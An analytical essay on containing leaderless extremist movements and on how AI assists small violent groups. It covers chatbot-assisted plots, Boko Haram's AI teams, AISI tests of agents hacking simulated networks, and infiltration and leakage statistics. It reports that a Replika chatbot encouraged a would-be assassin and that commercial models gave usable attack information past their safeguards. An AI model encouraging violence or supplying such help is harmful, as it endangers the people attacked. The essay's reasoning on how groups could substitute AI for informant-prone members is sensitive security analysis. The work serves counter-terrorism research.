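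Beam was right that scattered cells are hard to infiltrate, as the Italian police found in 1894. But because the cells are separate, nobody trains new attackers, so each one starts as a beginner. Nobody times attacks to reinforce one another, and when the police arrest a cell, nobody is responsible for replacing it. No one jointly planned the anarchist bombings that hit France, Spain and Italy between 1892 and 1894, although they came in such quick succession that many people took them for one campaign. The followers of Luigi Galleani, an Italian anarchist in the United States, were an exception. They worked together, and in June 1919 their bombs went off almost simultaneously in seven American cities.

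A movement without leaders also has nobody who can sign an agreement or order a halt to the violence. It has no funds, offices or reputation that might make it cautious. The violence ends only when enough individuals give it up or the police catch them.

### The Earth Liberation Front

The Earth Liberation Front (ELF) organised much as Beam had recommended, but for very different ends. Its supporters shared a name, a cause and a type of target, mostly the property of businesses they blamed for damaging nature. The largest prosecution concerned a group around Eugene, Oregon, known as the Family. EBSCO's *Operation Backfire* puts the damage from the Family's arsons and other crimes at about $48 million. The most famous of these crimes was a fire at a ski resort in Vail, Colorado, which the group said was meant to protect lynx habitat.

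In 2004 the FBI merged seven investigations into Operation Backfire. According to *Know Your History*, an account by the Civil Liberties Defense Center that is sympathetic to the activists, the case came to court only because one member, Jacob Ferguson, informed on his comrades. He travelled the country wearing a hidden recorder. In January 2006 a grand jury indicted eleven people on 65 counts for attacks in five western states (Claims Journal, 2006). The number indicted eventually reached seventeen. Ferguson helped convict ten of them and received probation in 2008, according to the news report *An arsonist who testified against radical environmentalists is back in jail* (2011).

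According to a user-made timeline on the site Preceden, investigators had no leads on the Vail fire for years. If the timeline is correct, Ferguson's cooperation led to charges against three people even though he had not taken part in the fire, and two of the three then became informants. The ELF's lack of central command may have protected separate cells from one another, but inside the Family people knew each other well enough for one defector to expose most of them.

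The arrests may not have ended the campaign. The 2006 indictment covered attacks from 1996 to 2001, the last of which took place some three years before the FBI combined its investigations and more than four years before the charges. Either the members had largely stopped by then or the authorities did not know about later attacks. If they had stopped, fear of the police may have contributed. The Intercept (2019) reports that eco-activists became the Justice Department's top domestic terrorism concern after the attacks of September 2001, following years of lobbying by the fur and biomedical industries. Members may also have grown tired of the campaign.

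Operation Backfire made it much harder for the Family to start again, although the FBI was still looking for four fugitives in November 2008. Measuring its effect on everyone else who might have used the ELF's name would require comparing attacks by people outside the Family before and after the arrests, and the prosecutions of one cell do not provide that comparison. The prosecutions do show that investigators could take almost a decade to charge a group whose members knew one another. Such a delay would be serious if the attacks were aimed at people.

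### Terrorgram

Terrorgram was a network on the messaging service Telegram whose participants shared white supremacist propaganda and praised killers. Courthouse News' *'Terrorgram Collective' leaders indicted on charges of soliciting hate crimes and assassinations* describes it as decentralised. Its promoters hoped to start a race war and hasten the collapse of the government. Their propaganda is thought to have inspired at least two mass-casualty attacks outside the United States.

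Prosecutors identified two leaders of the Terrorgram network, Dallas Humber in California and Matthew Allison in Idaho. Humber's part in a shooting in Bratislava, the Slovak capital, suggests what their leadership involved. The gunman had spent three years in the network and often communicated with Humber online, according to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology. She praised the attack less than an hour after it happened, and both she and Allison shared his manifesto. Beam had expected his cells to take their cues from events, but Terrorgram's participants also had leaders telling them which events to admire, and the authorities could arrest those leaders.

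Federal agents arrested Humber and Allison on 5 September 2024. According to the ADL, an American organisation that monitors extremism, the State Department designated the Terrorgram Collective and its leaders as global terrorists in January 2025. Designation is a sanction aimed mainly at money and property, and a person acting alone on free propaganda needs little of either. Humber pleaded guilty, and in December 2025 a judge sentenced her to 30 years, according to the Justice Department's *Leader of Transnational Terrorist Group Sentenced to 30 Years in Prison*. Allison pleaded not guilty, and his case was still open when GNET reported on her sentence.

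It is too early to count Terrorgram as finished. Raw Story's *'Ruthless neo-Nazi terrorist' grooms new attackers from inside jail* (2025) reported prosecutors' claim that Humber, while in jail awaiting sentence, had "continued to coordinate" with members and other attackers by letter, telephone and video call. The arrests also did not remove copies of its publications that readers had already saved.

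Other networks remained active. In August 2026 a member of 764, a separate network that targets children online, received a record 77-year federal sentence (CBS News, *Member of online extremist network "764" gets record 77 years in prison*, 2026). The case means that the end of one network would not necessarily reduce the number of people drawn to this kind of violence, but it is not evidence that Terrorgram survived under another name.

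### Would AI make up for the lack of organisation?

AI could help a scattered movement most with training. Unlike a pamphlet, a chatbot can answer questions, explain a problem again and suggest another approach. CSIS expects a modest rise in the competence of "lower-level actors" as a result. It also notes that untrained attackers often fail because of stress, inexperience or poor logistics. A chatbot's advice does not give them practice under pressure. Dynamite likewise gave people great destructive power without the skill or steadiness to use it well.

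AI would do less for coordination between strangers. Two strangers do not start acting together just because each consults a chatbot, even if they get similar answers. They still need a common channel, which police can watch or join. However, if AI replaced some of a cell's members, Beam's phantom cells could shrink to one person each and lose the weakness that exposed the Family.

A movement can sustain pressure only if its attackers remain free after their first attack or new attackers keep coming forward. An attacker who has to be present usually risks death or arrest, however well he prepared. That would change if AI made it practical to attack repeatedly from a distance, for example with drones. Cronin argues that individuals can now perform functions that once required a trained army, and that although they are less competent, they are "good enough to kill". Such attacks would worry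 a government even if most of them failed.

As for the supply of new attackers, CSIS suggests that extremist chatbots could act as recruiter, mentor and confidant to isolated people. Chatbots might then do some of what Humber, a human promoter, did for the Bratislava gunman. But most people who encounter extremist material reject it, and more patient encouragement would not necessarily change that.

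Jennifer Spindel points out in Law and colleagues that Nobel collected no information about the groups that used his dynamite, whereas a Chinese drone manufacturer received location data each time one of its drones took off. Some AI companies can observe their users similarly. The makers of open-weight models largely cannot, because anyone can download those models and run them privately.

### How much can three cases establish?

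These cases were chosen because they resemble the problem of AI-enabled actors, and historians and prosecutors documented them because they were dramatic, so they are not a random sample. Like most case studies, they leave out movements that faded after two or three attacks. Well-known categories can also leave out large campaigns. Randall Law criticises Cronin's use of a standard scheme of terrorist "waves" because it ignores what he considers the largest terrorist campaign of the nineteenth century, the violence of the Ku Klux Klan and other white supremacists after the American Civil War.

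In each case, several possible causes changed together. Italy improved its police, tolerated unions and stopped mistreating anarchist prisoners around the same time, so no one can say how far attacks would have fallen with only one of those changes. Comparing Italy with Spain helps, but the two countries also differed in wealth and in how much support their governments had. Of the three movements, only the anarchists' campaign ended long enough ago for historians to be confident that it is over.

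Three cases are still enough to disprove the claim that a movement without leaders cannot be contained. The anarchist wave declined although the police could not identify many of the attackers, and the Family's lack of a central command did not protect its members. The cases can't establish how often or how quickly containment succeeds. The anarchist attacks took more than forty years to die out, and most governments outside Russia could survive the loss of life.

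## What does AI give small extremist groups?

By late 2026 it was clear that some violent extremists used AI to prepare attacks, but less clear how much it helped them. Police cases and interviews with former militants document people using chatbots for planning and for information, such as answers to technical questions. There is some evidence that chatbots have encouraged people who were already considering violence. AI agents, which can carry out a long series of tasks on a computer without supervision, could in principle do the work of several group members, but the evidence for that comes almost entirely from tests.

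### Plots in Europe and North America

Renard, Cook and Vlagyimirova (2026) looked for terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025 in which the plotters had used generative AI. Their analysis for the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague, *“Tell me how to make a bomb”*, examines what part chatbots played in preparing violence and leaves out propaganda, which other researchers had already studied. It gives the number of plots as "at least eleven" but covers twelve, so the safest count is about a dozen in just under two years.

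A dozen AI-assisted plots is a small share of known plots. EU countries alone reported 45 completed, foiled or failed attacks in 2025, according to Europol figures published by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The two counts cover different areas and use different definitions, but most known plotters seem either not to have used AI or to have left no trace of it that the authorities made public. The true number of AI-assisted plots is probably higher than a dozen, because a plot is counted only if somebody discovers the use of AI and discloses it.

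In the best-documented cases, that discovery came too late to prevent anything. In January 2025 a soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas and died there. ASIS International reports that investigators later found logs showing he had asked ChatGPT about explosives and avoiding the police. In May 2025 a 16-year-old boy stabbed three girls at his school in Pirkkala, Finland, after using a chatbot for months to refine a manifesto and a plan. *AI at the Centre* (Baumgartner, 2025) reports that he revealed his intentions to others only by emailing the manifesto to a newspaper just before the attack. The following month, a man arrested for throwing a homemade bomb onto subway tracks in New York said that he had "used AI" to help make it.

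Police in Montreal acted earlier, arresting a teenager in late August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack. They allege that the suspect used AI in the planning. Most details are still secret, so there is no public evidence that this use of AI led police to the suspect. A tip from a classmate or parent would fit the published facts equally well.

GNET groups Las Vegas and Pirkkala with three other attacks: the bombing of a clinic in Palm Springs, California, a knife attack in Tira, Israel, and a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. It argues that the five expose a "critical detection gap". But all five attacks were carried out, so they would almost inevitably show failures of detection. To estimate how often the authorities catch AI-enabled plotters in time, researchers would also need to know how police found the ones they stopped, and prosecutors often have reasons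 to keep that secret.

It is also difficult to show that AI changed the outcome of any of these attacks. Wells (2025), in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, reviewed the Las Vegas, Pirkkala and New York cases and concluded that AI had supplied no capability in them that would have been difficult to get by other means. The boy who stabbed his classmates in Pirkkala, for example, needed no technical advice to do it. Wells also doubted that all three cases were terrorism. By December 2025, Broekaert and Webber (2025), in *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, had collected more incidents and foiled plots. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cites their survey but still describes the evidence that AI improved the results of attacks as limited.

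This is less reassuring than it may seem. Nobody can observe how an attack would have gone without the chatbot, and a plotter who could have found the same information in a library might have given up before finding it. If AI mainly saves effort, more people would complete their preparations, and a review of individual cases would probably miss that increase.

### Delhi and north-east Nigeria

A group with ties to a larger organisation carried out the bombing near the Red Fort in Delhi in November 2025. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda had used ChatGPT beforehand to research bomb-making. India's National Investigation Agency made the same allegation in a charge sheet filed in May 2026. According to CSIS, the principal accused learned from YouTube as well as ChatGPT, which suggests that he could have managed with older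 sources. The passage that CSIS quotes concerns a rocket, while the Delhi explosion came from a car. The charge sheet is therefore good evidence that the cell consulted a chatbot, but not that the chatbot contributed to the bomb that killed people.

Much fuller evidence comes from Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in north-east Nigeria. Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge interviewed 27 of its former members over 57 sessions in summer 2025 and early 2026, as she explains in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026). According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, the interviewees said both main factions used commercial chatbots before, during and after operations, asking for help with weapons, tactics and security, and afterwards asking what had gone wrong.

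Islamic State operatives and other jihadist contacts trained selected faction commanders to use AI, and one session included 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. These contacts also supplied laptops and helped with accounts and paid subscriptions. Each faction set up dedicated AI teams, which had five to 20 people according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools themselves, so they sent questions to a commander or team member, who consulted a chatbot and sent back an answer.

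Boko Haram's use of AI therefore added support jobs rather than reducing them, and an intelligence service might try to recruit the trainers, account holders and team members who filled them. A group of five could not copy this arrangement but might not need to, because its members could put their questions to a chatbot directly, while a large insurgency needs a team to handle questions from hundreds of fighters. The small group would still lack the training, which Boko Haram got through personal contact with other jihadists.

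At the front, AI may have saved some manpower. One former fighter recalled an operation in which the group sent 200 men and lost 60. He said AI helped them learn that it sometimes made sense to send only 20. Of the documented cases, this comes closest to AI letting fewer people do the same work, but it depends on one man's account of why his commanders changed their methods.

Juelich's study does not measure how much AI improved Boko Haram's capabilities or claim that any attack would have been impossible without it. The interviewees described more powerful explosives and better-coordinated attacks, but foreign operatives were visiting the camps in the same years, and an experienced jihadist can give advice on explosives without AI. Former members may also have exaggerated, or credited a fashionable tool with what they had learned from experience. Most of the use they described dates from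 2024, so it involved much weaker models and older safeguards than today's.

### Information and biological weapons

In nearly all the cases above, people used a chatbot as a source of information. The makers of commercial models try to prevent this, but when researchers tested 27 models with requests based on real terrorist cases, about a third of the requests produced usable information, according to the German broadcaster DW.

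*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* argues that easier access to knowledge raises both the rate at which people attempt attacks and the rate at which those attempts succeed. But an attacker must still obtain materials, build a weapon and deploy it without anyone noticing. Stabbings and shootings take little preparation and little knowledge that attackers don't already have, so a chatbot adds little. It can help most with attacks that require scarce knowledge, which is why much of the worry concerns biological weapons.

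By December 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested more than 30 advanced models over two years. It found that they far surpassed PhD-level experts in some aspects of chemistry and biology, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). In 2026 the New York Times had biosecurity experts question publicly available chatbots, which gave them detailed suggestions about several stages of a biological attack. Alexe (2026), in *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface*, takes this as a sign that chatbots may lower long-standing barriers.

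None of these results measures uplift. To measure it, researchers would have to give AI to one group, withhold it from a similar group, and compare what each managed to do, preferably in hands-on laboratory work with harmless materials. The UK government (2025) says AISI's results come from "controlled tests, not real-world use", but "controlled" here refers to the conditions in which AISI tested the models, not to a comparison between people with and without AI. The users in the New York Times exercise were experts, who could recognise a good answer and knew what to ask next, whereas a novice might not be able to do either.

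CSIS gives several reasons why good answers from AI may not lead to a working weapon. Laboratory work depends on practical knowledge that people learn by doing it. An attacker also needs equipment and materials, has to avoid infecting himself, and can't control the weather or other conditions during release. CSIS expects militant groups to need considerable expertise, funding and support to overcome these obstacles. Such support usually involves other people, which would again expose a small group to the informers it hopes to avoid.

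Better models will probably weaken some of these obstacles sooner than others. A model that can diagnose a failed experiment from a description makes up for some of the missing experience. CSIS accepts that advanced models increasingly outperform trained experts at troubleshooting laboratory procedures, but a model cannot supply a laboratory. Interest in such weapons is also limited so far. Some of the former Boko Haram members told Juelich they were open to using weapons that kill on a mass scale, but the movement's use of AI remained conventional.

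### Encouragement

Militant groups have always given their members encouragement as well as instructions, and AI can now provide some of that encouragement. In the best-known case, Jaswant Singh Chail went to Windsor Castle with a crossbow in December 2021 to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had created a chatbot called Sarai with the companion app Replika. When he told it he was an assassin, it said it still loved him, and days before the attempt it assured him that he could go through with it. ICCT says AI played a pivotal role in the attack.

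"Pivotal" may be too strong a word for the chatbot's role. Chail was already calling himself an assassin when he sought its reassurance, so the exchanges are better evidence that a chatbot can keep a person committed to a plan than that it can give him one. Still, Chail had no comrades, and the chatbot gave him the reassurance that a nervous recruit used to get from them.

It is less clear whether extremists can produce such effects deliberately. CSIS cites a report that at least one group affiliated with al-Qaeda has issued a guide to radicalising potential recruits with chatbots. Jonathan Hall, the UK's reviewer of terrorism legislation, warned of chatbots built to radicalise people, but GNET published an article questioning how much evidence he had. In 2025, Wells found little sign that AI-made propaganda appealed to its audience more than older propaganda did, or that it had reached new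 audiences. Experiments have since shown that AI can change political opinions in conversation, but deciding to kill is a much larger step than changing an opinion.

GNET's later article on the five attacks raises a different possibility, that ordinary chatbots might shape a user's grievances and intentions without any extremist directing them. If so, there would be no recruiter for the police to find. The evidence for this is a handful of cases in which troubled people talked to chatbots at length and then attacked someone. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so some attackers would have used them whether or not the chatbots influenced them.

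### Work done by agents

A chatbot that gives advice leaves the rest of the work to the user, but an agent could do more of it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that agents could help a criminal at every stage, from planning a crime to carrying it out. This kind of help would matter most for containment because it could replace the people who now do research, raise money or write software for a group. Nobody in the cases described above is known to have used an agent this way.

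The clearest evidence of what agents can do comes from computer hacking. AISI builds simulated company networks and tests whether a model can break into them without human help. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI then built harder networks in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a way in.

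Two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy within months. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both succeeded in every run they completed, using routes its designers had not intended, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Few people have the skills to do the same work, and a militant group that needed such people would have had to recruit or hire them.

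The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards against hacking, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with them. No security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models a head start. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate assessment on real software and hardware, found that GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of hard challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the most difficult class. The improvement was large in both sets of tests. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre responded to AISI's result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

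Safeguards on commercial models would matter less if open-weight models caught up. In AISI's tests during 2025, open-weight models were six to ten months behind the best closed models at hacking. By 2026 the gap had shrunk to about four months, according to the news site The Decoder. If the gap stayed that short, a model with abilities like GPT-6.2 Astra's would be free to download in the first half of 2027. But AISI warns that the smaller gap is no guide to whether open-weight models will match closed models' more recent jumps in ability.

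Most militants also aren't trying to break into company networks. They could do so to steal money or disrupt a service people depend on, but few hacks have the immediate effect of a bomb in a crowd. A militant who wants to kill people still has to acquire a weapon and usually carry it to them, and tests on simulated networks don't measure whether AI helps with that. The work agents could take over is desk work. Fraud is a likely example, since CSIS expects AI to help militants raise money through phishing, forged documents and fake charities. Criminals already use AI this way.

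### Cumulative change or a new stage?

Researchers disagree about how large the overall effect will be. CSIS expects it to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", partly because militant groups tend to be cautious about new technology. A new method that fails can kill members or lead the police to them, and testing it attracts attention. Guns and a few types of bomb accounted for over 80 per cent of terrorist attacks in the past decade. On this view, AI will mostly help people do familiar things somewhat better, but it won't give them nerve or practice.

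To explain why militants had been slow to adopt AI, Wells compared them with organised criminals, who by 2025 were using it widely for fraud, fake identity papers and hacking. Lack of money or skill cannot explain much of the difference, since many of the tools are free and easy to use. Old, hierarchical criminal organisations had also adopted AI, which weakens the explanation that an ageing hierarchy made al-Qaeda cautious. Wells thought militants might have found their existing methods good enough. A fraudster makes more money if AI lets him write a thousand convincing messages instead of ten, but a man planning a knife attack has no use for extra plans.

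Others see a new stage. In November 2025 the Middle East Media Research Institute, which monitors jihadist media, published a 117-page report declaring a "new era of terrorism" (Swindle, 2025, *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals*). It argued that the greatest dangers from terrorists' use of AI could not be predicted. That may be true, but it is hard to test and gives little help in deciding what to prepare for. Juelich claims more specifically that researchers have significantly underestimated how widely and systematically militants use AI.

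The sceptics look at past attacks and at how militants adopted earlier technologies, while those who see a new stage rely more on tests of models and on what militants say about their own plans and methods. *In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues, 2026) supports the sceptics. It analyses 41 official reports from 23 EU countries, in which security services describe a threat that is persistent but not fundamentally transformed. The number of attacks in the EU also fell, from 58 in 2024 to 45 in 2025. Some researchers do not fit neatly on either side. Clara Broekaert, for example, helped document the surge in cases, but she and Clarke also warn against assuming that every destructive tactic a technology makes possible will transform terrorism.

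More recent evidence has made parts of the sceptical case out of date. In September 2025 Wells called militants' adoption of AI "largely ad hoc and experimental". By then, Boko Haram's factions had been receiving organised training in AI for about two years, in camps that outside researchers could not observe. His mistake was reasonable, but it shows that a lack of public cases proves little. The official reports that Lecerf and colleagues analysed date mostly from 2025, so they describe a threat from people using older models.

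The CSIS brief was published in July 2026, before AISI's results on Zero Energy. One of its arguments was that militants are rarely elite scientists or engineers and so cannot make full use of advanced technology. That argument was already weaker for AI than for most technologies, because people can ask a chatbot questions in ordinary language, and it is weaker still for a model that can break into a network without human help. The brief's other arguments, about materials, nerve and practical experience, are still sound because none of the new tests required a model to obtain a weapon or a person to use one under stress.

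The growing number of known cases is not conclusive either. Wells predicted that AI would appear in more investigations simply because so many people were starting to use chatbots instead of search engines. The increase from the three cases he discussed to ICCT's dozen could reflect that shift or a growing threat.

Modest changes could together have serious effects, even if nobody invents a new weapon. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 people in a country attempt an attack each year and 10 per cent of them succeed, so there are two successful attacks. If AI raised the number of attempts to 30 and the success rate to 15 per cent, there would be four or five, more than twice as many.

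Who receives help from AI also matters for containment. So far, no well-documented case shows a group using AI in place of a member who might have informed on it. The attackers in Las Vegas and Pirkkala used AI, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that they would have looked for accomplices without it. The Delhi cell still had several members, and Boko Haram assigned extra people to work with AI.

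## Would infiltration still work?

Infiltration can end a group because members know about one another, so one person who talks can expose the rest. The police might recruit an existing member, send in an officer under a false identity, or arrest a member for something minor and offer him a shorter sentence in return for information. That person tells them who the others are and where they meet. The police follow those people to find more, then try to arrest everyone at about the same time, before they can scatter. Some of the prisoners will talk too. Members still free have to wonder who betrayed them, and hunting for the traitor leaves them less time for attacks.

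Ross and Gurr (1989), in *Why Terrorism Subsides*, asked why terrorism had declined in Canada and the United States. In Canada, federal and provincial police increased surveillance of the Quebec Liberation Front, a separatist group, and used informants. Arrests and convictions followed between late 1970 and 1972, other activists fled abroad, and the violence ended in 1972. In the passage that Jones and Libicki quote, Ross and Gurr say only that these events "coincided" with the end of the violence.

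They also credit the FBI and local police with infiltrating militant groups of every political kind. But police can make arrests by tracing a car or finding a good witness, so the arrests that broke up the Black Liberation Army and the United Freedom Front do not show how often an informer leads police to a small group.

Italy provides a clearer example of what arrested members can contribute. It offered shorter sentences to militants who informed, and 389 had accepted by 1989, according to Jones and Libicki. The offer worked because the prisoners knew people who were still free.

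### The argument over the IRA's informers

The Provisional IRA was a much larger organisation, and writers disagree about how much informers influenced its decision to stop fighting. The IRA had an internal security unit that looked for British agents. In 2003 a suspected member of that unit denied public allegations that he was himself an agent, code-named Stakeknife. In December 2005 Denis Donaldson, an administrator for the IRA's political ally Sinn Féin, admitted that he had been informing since the 1980s. According to a book review in the Irish magazine Village, many academics and commentators concluded from such cases that informers had fatally compromised the IRA and that British intelligence was vital in forcing it to make peace.

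Leahy (2020), in *British Intelligence, the IRA and the Northern Ireland Peace Process*, rejects that conclusion after ten years of research. He argues that the IRA's leaders ended the campaign by 1998 because the two sides had fought to a stalemate and because Sinn Féin had not won over most Irish nationalist voters. According to The Irish News' *Academic says IRA were not infiltrated into a surrender* (2020), he also thinks many of the covert operations against the IRA were counterproductive.

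Part of Leahy's evidence is that huge shipments of Libyan weapons reached Ireland in the mid-1980s, which would have been difficult if British agents had been close to the IRA's leadership. An Phoblacht repeats this point with approval, along with a claim that the IRA called its ceasefire from a position of military strength, but as a republican newspaper it has an obvious interest in that version. A full arsenal is also weaker evidence than it seems, because an informer can still betray the people who are about to use the weapons.

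By contrast, The Broken Elbow's blog post *An Observation On That Thesis About IRA Informers & The Peace Process* (2020) takes it as fact that British spies had left the IRA with no useful military option. The two accounts can be reconciled if informers helped keep the IRA's attacks down to a level that Britain could endure, because they would then have helped produce the stalemate that Leahy describes. Much of the evidence that could show how much informers contributed is still secret.

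The IRA could lose operations to informers for years and go on fighting, because it had other units and could recruit. A group of five has no such reserves, and one informer who learns its plans can put everyone else in prison.

### How much safer is a smaller group?

Suppose that each person who knows about a plot has a 5 per cent chance of exposing it in a given year, whether by informing, boasting or making a mistake. The figure is invented to show how the risk grows with the number of people who know. The chance that ten people all avoid exposing the plot is 0.95 to the power of ten, or about 60 per cent, which leaves about a 40 per cent chance of exposure. With three people the chance of exposure is about 14 per cent, and with one it is 5 per cent.

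The length of preparation affects the chance of exposure as much as the number of people involved. Three people who prepare for three years face a 37 per cent chance of exposure, nearly as high as ten people face in one year. If AI helped them finish in six months, the chance would be about 7 per cent.

This calculation assumes that each person's risk is independent of everyone else's, which is unrealistic. If the whole group uses one chat channel and the main danger is that the police will read it, removing seven members hardly makes the group safer. Close friends may all stay loyal or all lose heart. One arrest can lead to several others, or frighten the remaining members into being more careful.

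People also differ in how likely they are to talk, and a plotter will probably keep the comrades he trusts most. If seven of the ten each have a 7 per cent chance of exposing the plot and the other three each have a 1 per cent chance, the total risk is 42 per cent, about the same as before. Replacing those seven with AI would reduce the risk to 3 per cent, rather than the 14 per cent given by the simple calculation, which may therefore understate what a group gains by shrinking.

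*Terror Queues*, a mathematical model of plots and informants, relates the share of plots detected to the number of agents looking for them. Plotters who remain undetected attack at a rate µ, and each of the f available agents detects a given plot at a rate δ. An agent who finds a plot stays busy with it until the authorities stop it. When few agents are busy, the share of plots they detect before the plotters attack is roughly δf/(δf + µ).

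Suppose this share is a half. Doubling the number of agents raises the share to two-thirds, and doubling the number again raises it to four-fifths, so each extra agent adds less than the one before. If AI halved the time that plotters needed, µ would double and the share would fall from a half to a third. The police would then need twice as many agents to bring it back to a half. Smaller groups would probably also reduce δ, because an agent would have fewer people to meet in each plot.

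### Whose work can AI do?

AI lowers these risks only if it takes over work from people who would otherwise have known about the plot. CSIS lists translation, target research, planning and coding among the tasks AI can support, so AI can do much of the work of a translator, researcher or programmer, and a growing part of a planner's. It can also replace people whose faces or voices might identify them. A propaganda video about a May 2024 attack in Bamiyan, Afghanistan, used an AI-generated newsreader. CSIS expects such narrators to help propagandists avoid identification and capture.

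Someone still has to buy materials, move them and carry out the attack, unless the target is a computer network. One person can do all three, but he will have to deal with sellers, neighbours and perhaps delivery drivers, who owe him no loyalty. If he asks someone else to be a courier without explaining why, the courier has less to tell the police but may still become suspicious.

The jobs that AI can do also differ in how much the people who used to do them could reveal about a group. A translator of propaganda may know nothing about a planned attack, so replacing him with software protects the group's media operation more than the attack. A planner knows nearly everything, so a group would gain the most secrecy by doing without a human planner. It is still unclear how well AI can do that job for people with no experience of violence.

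*Suspicious preoperational activities and law enforcement interdiction of terrorist plots* found that the police were more likely to stop a plot when the plotters made threats, watched a target, or recruited or raised money. The police might lose some of these clues if a group uses AI in place of members, because the group has less need to recruit and may need less money. It may also do some of its research on targets from a desk. But AI doesn't stop plotters from making threats, and many make them for reasons that have little to do with the practical needs of the plot.

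### What lone plotters give away

Researchers call it leakage when an attacker reveals his intention to others beforehand. The best-known figures come from Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert's study of 119 people in the United States and Europe who had carried out or planned attacks alone. Other people knew about the plotter's extremist beliefs in 79 per cent of cases, family or friends knew that he intended to commit terrorism in 64 per cent, and somebody knew details of his preparations in 58 per cent, according to the summary in *An exploratory analysis of leakage warning behavior in lone-actor terrorists* (Rose and Morrison, 2021).

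These figures are surprisingly high for people who supposedly worked alone, and some of those people did not. In *Bombing Alone*, a review of the study, the psychiatrist Welner objects that the sample included isolated pairs and even Timothy McVeigh, the Oklahoma City bomber, who had co-conspirators. Someone who can work with a partner may also be more willing to talk to friends, which would raise the figures.

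*Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation* (Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues, 2018) looked more closely at 55 lone actors, 43 of them from the same 119, and excluded pairs and trios. Of the 55, 86 per cent had voiced extremist convictions to somebody, and a third had expressed a wish to commit an unspecified attack. Only 26 per cent had revealed a specific intention, such as whom they meant to kill. This last figure is the most useful for prevention, because many people voice extreme views and never hurt anyone.

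Most of the 55 were also careless. Only 26 per cent took any steps to keep their plots secret, and only 6 per cent protected their data. Some left bomb-making manuals in plain sight. Nearly half came into contact with the authorities while preparing, often over unrelated crimes, and 27 per cent were already suspected of involvement in terrorism.

Of the 55 lone actors, 62 per cent had contact with other radicals or extremists, and 29 per cent had help with their preparations. *Scattered Attacks*, a more theoretical article, also starts from the recurrent finding that most lone actors have personal ties to radical networks or have taken part in radical movements. An informant in such a network could therefore hear about someone who belongs to no group.

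One reason not to rely too heavily on these percentages is that Schuurman and colleagues chose the cases with the most information about planning, and people who talk tend to leave more information behind. They also warn that the few who avoid leakage and take secrecy seriously are among the most dangerous, such as Anders Breivik, who murdered 77 people in Norway in 2011. Most of the cases in the study date from before 2011, long before a plotter could ask a chatbot how to be more careful.

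Rose and Morrison's own study covers 31 people in the United States inspired by Islamic State, only 12 of whom acted entirely alone. Of the 26 who leaked, two began their attacks, compared with three of the five who did not leak. The sample is very small and includes only convicted people, so it leaves out attackers who died.

The comparison is also partly circular, because the researchers counted what a plotter told a supposed fellow supporter as leakage, and some of those supporters worked for the FBI. Of the 26 plotters who leaked, 22 had talked with undercover FBI agents or informants, while none of the five who did not leak had. But 22 of the 31 had also leaked to relatives, friends, the public or the police, so most would have counted as leakers even if conversations with supposed supporters were excluded.

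A careful attacker may give little warning, as the 2018 attack on the Tree of Life synagogue in Pittsburgh shows. Robert Bowers posted often on the social network Gab but avoided stating any violent plan. According to *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, the only post that counted as leakage appeared about a minute before he attacked, too late for police to use it.

### How did the authorities find the plots they stopped?

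*The Plots that Failed* (Dahl, 2011) examines 176 failed plots against American targets. It finds that the authorities usually had precise information about a particular plot, and rarely stopped one by piecing together scattered clues. The information came most often from ground-level work inside the country rather than from foreign espionage.

*Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017), by START, a research consortium at the University of Maryland, examines 121 plots between 1993 and 2017. Some kind of intervention wholly or partly foiled 82 per cent of them.

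| Main way a plot was foiled | Share of foiled plots |
|---|---|
| Surveillance | 36% |
| Informant | 29% |
| Tip from the community | 14% |
| Intervention in the field | 13% |
| Separate investigation | 4% |
| Tip from family | 3% |
| Other | 1% |

An informant or a tip was the main cause in 46 per cent of the foiled plots. Surveillance often has to begin with a tip too, because the police need a reason to watch a particular person. Of the 114 plots for which START could establish the stage of discovery, the authorities learned of 61 when the plotter first communicated his intention and another 30 only when he was already carrying out the attack.

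Two-thirds of the plots involved a single person, but START classes only 14 per cent as the work of true "lone wolves", who had no outside guidance and no face-to-face contact with people they took for fellow jihadists. Among those classed as certain or possible lone wolves, 63 per cent had some success, compared with about a fifth of all the plots. Part of that gap arises because the definition excludes anyone who met an undercover officer and believed him to be a fellow jihadist, and so leaves out some of the people whom infiltration stopped. The rest of the gap is probably real, which is a reason to worry about anyone who can prepare an attack without meeting a like-minded person.

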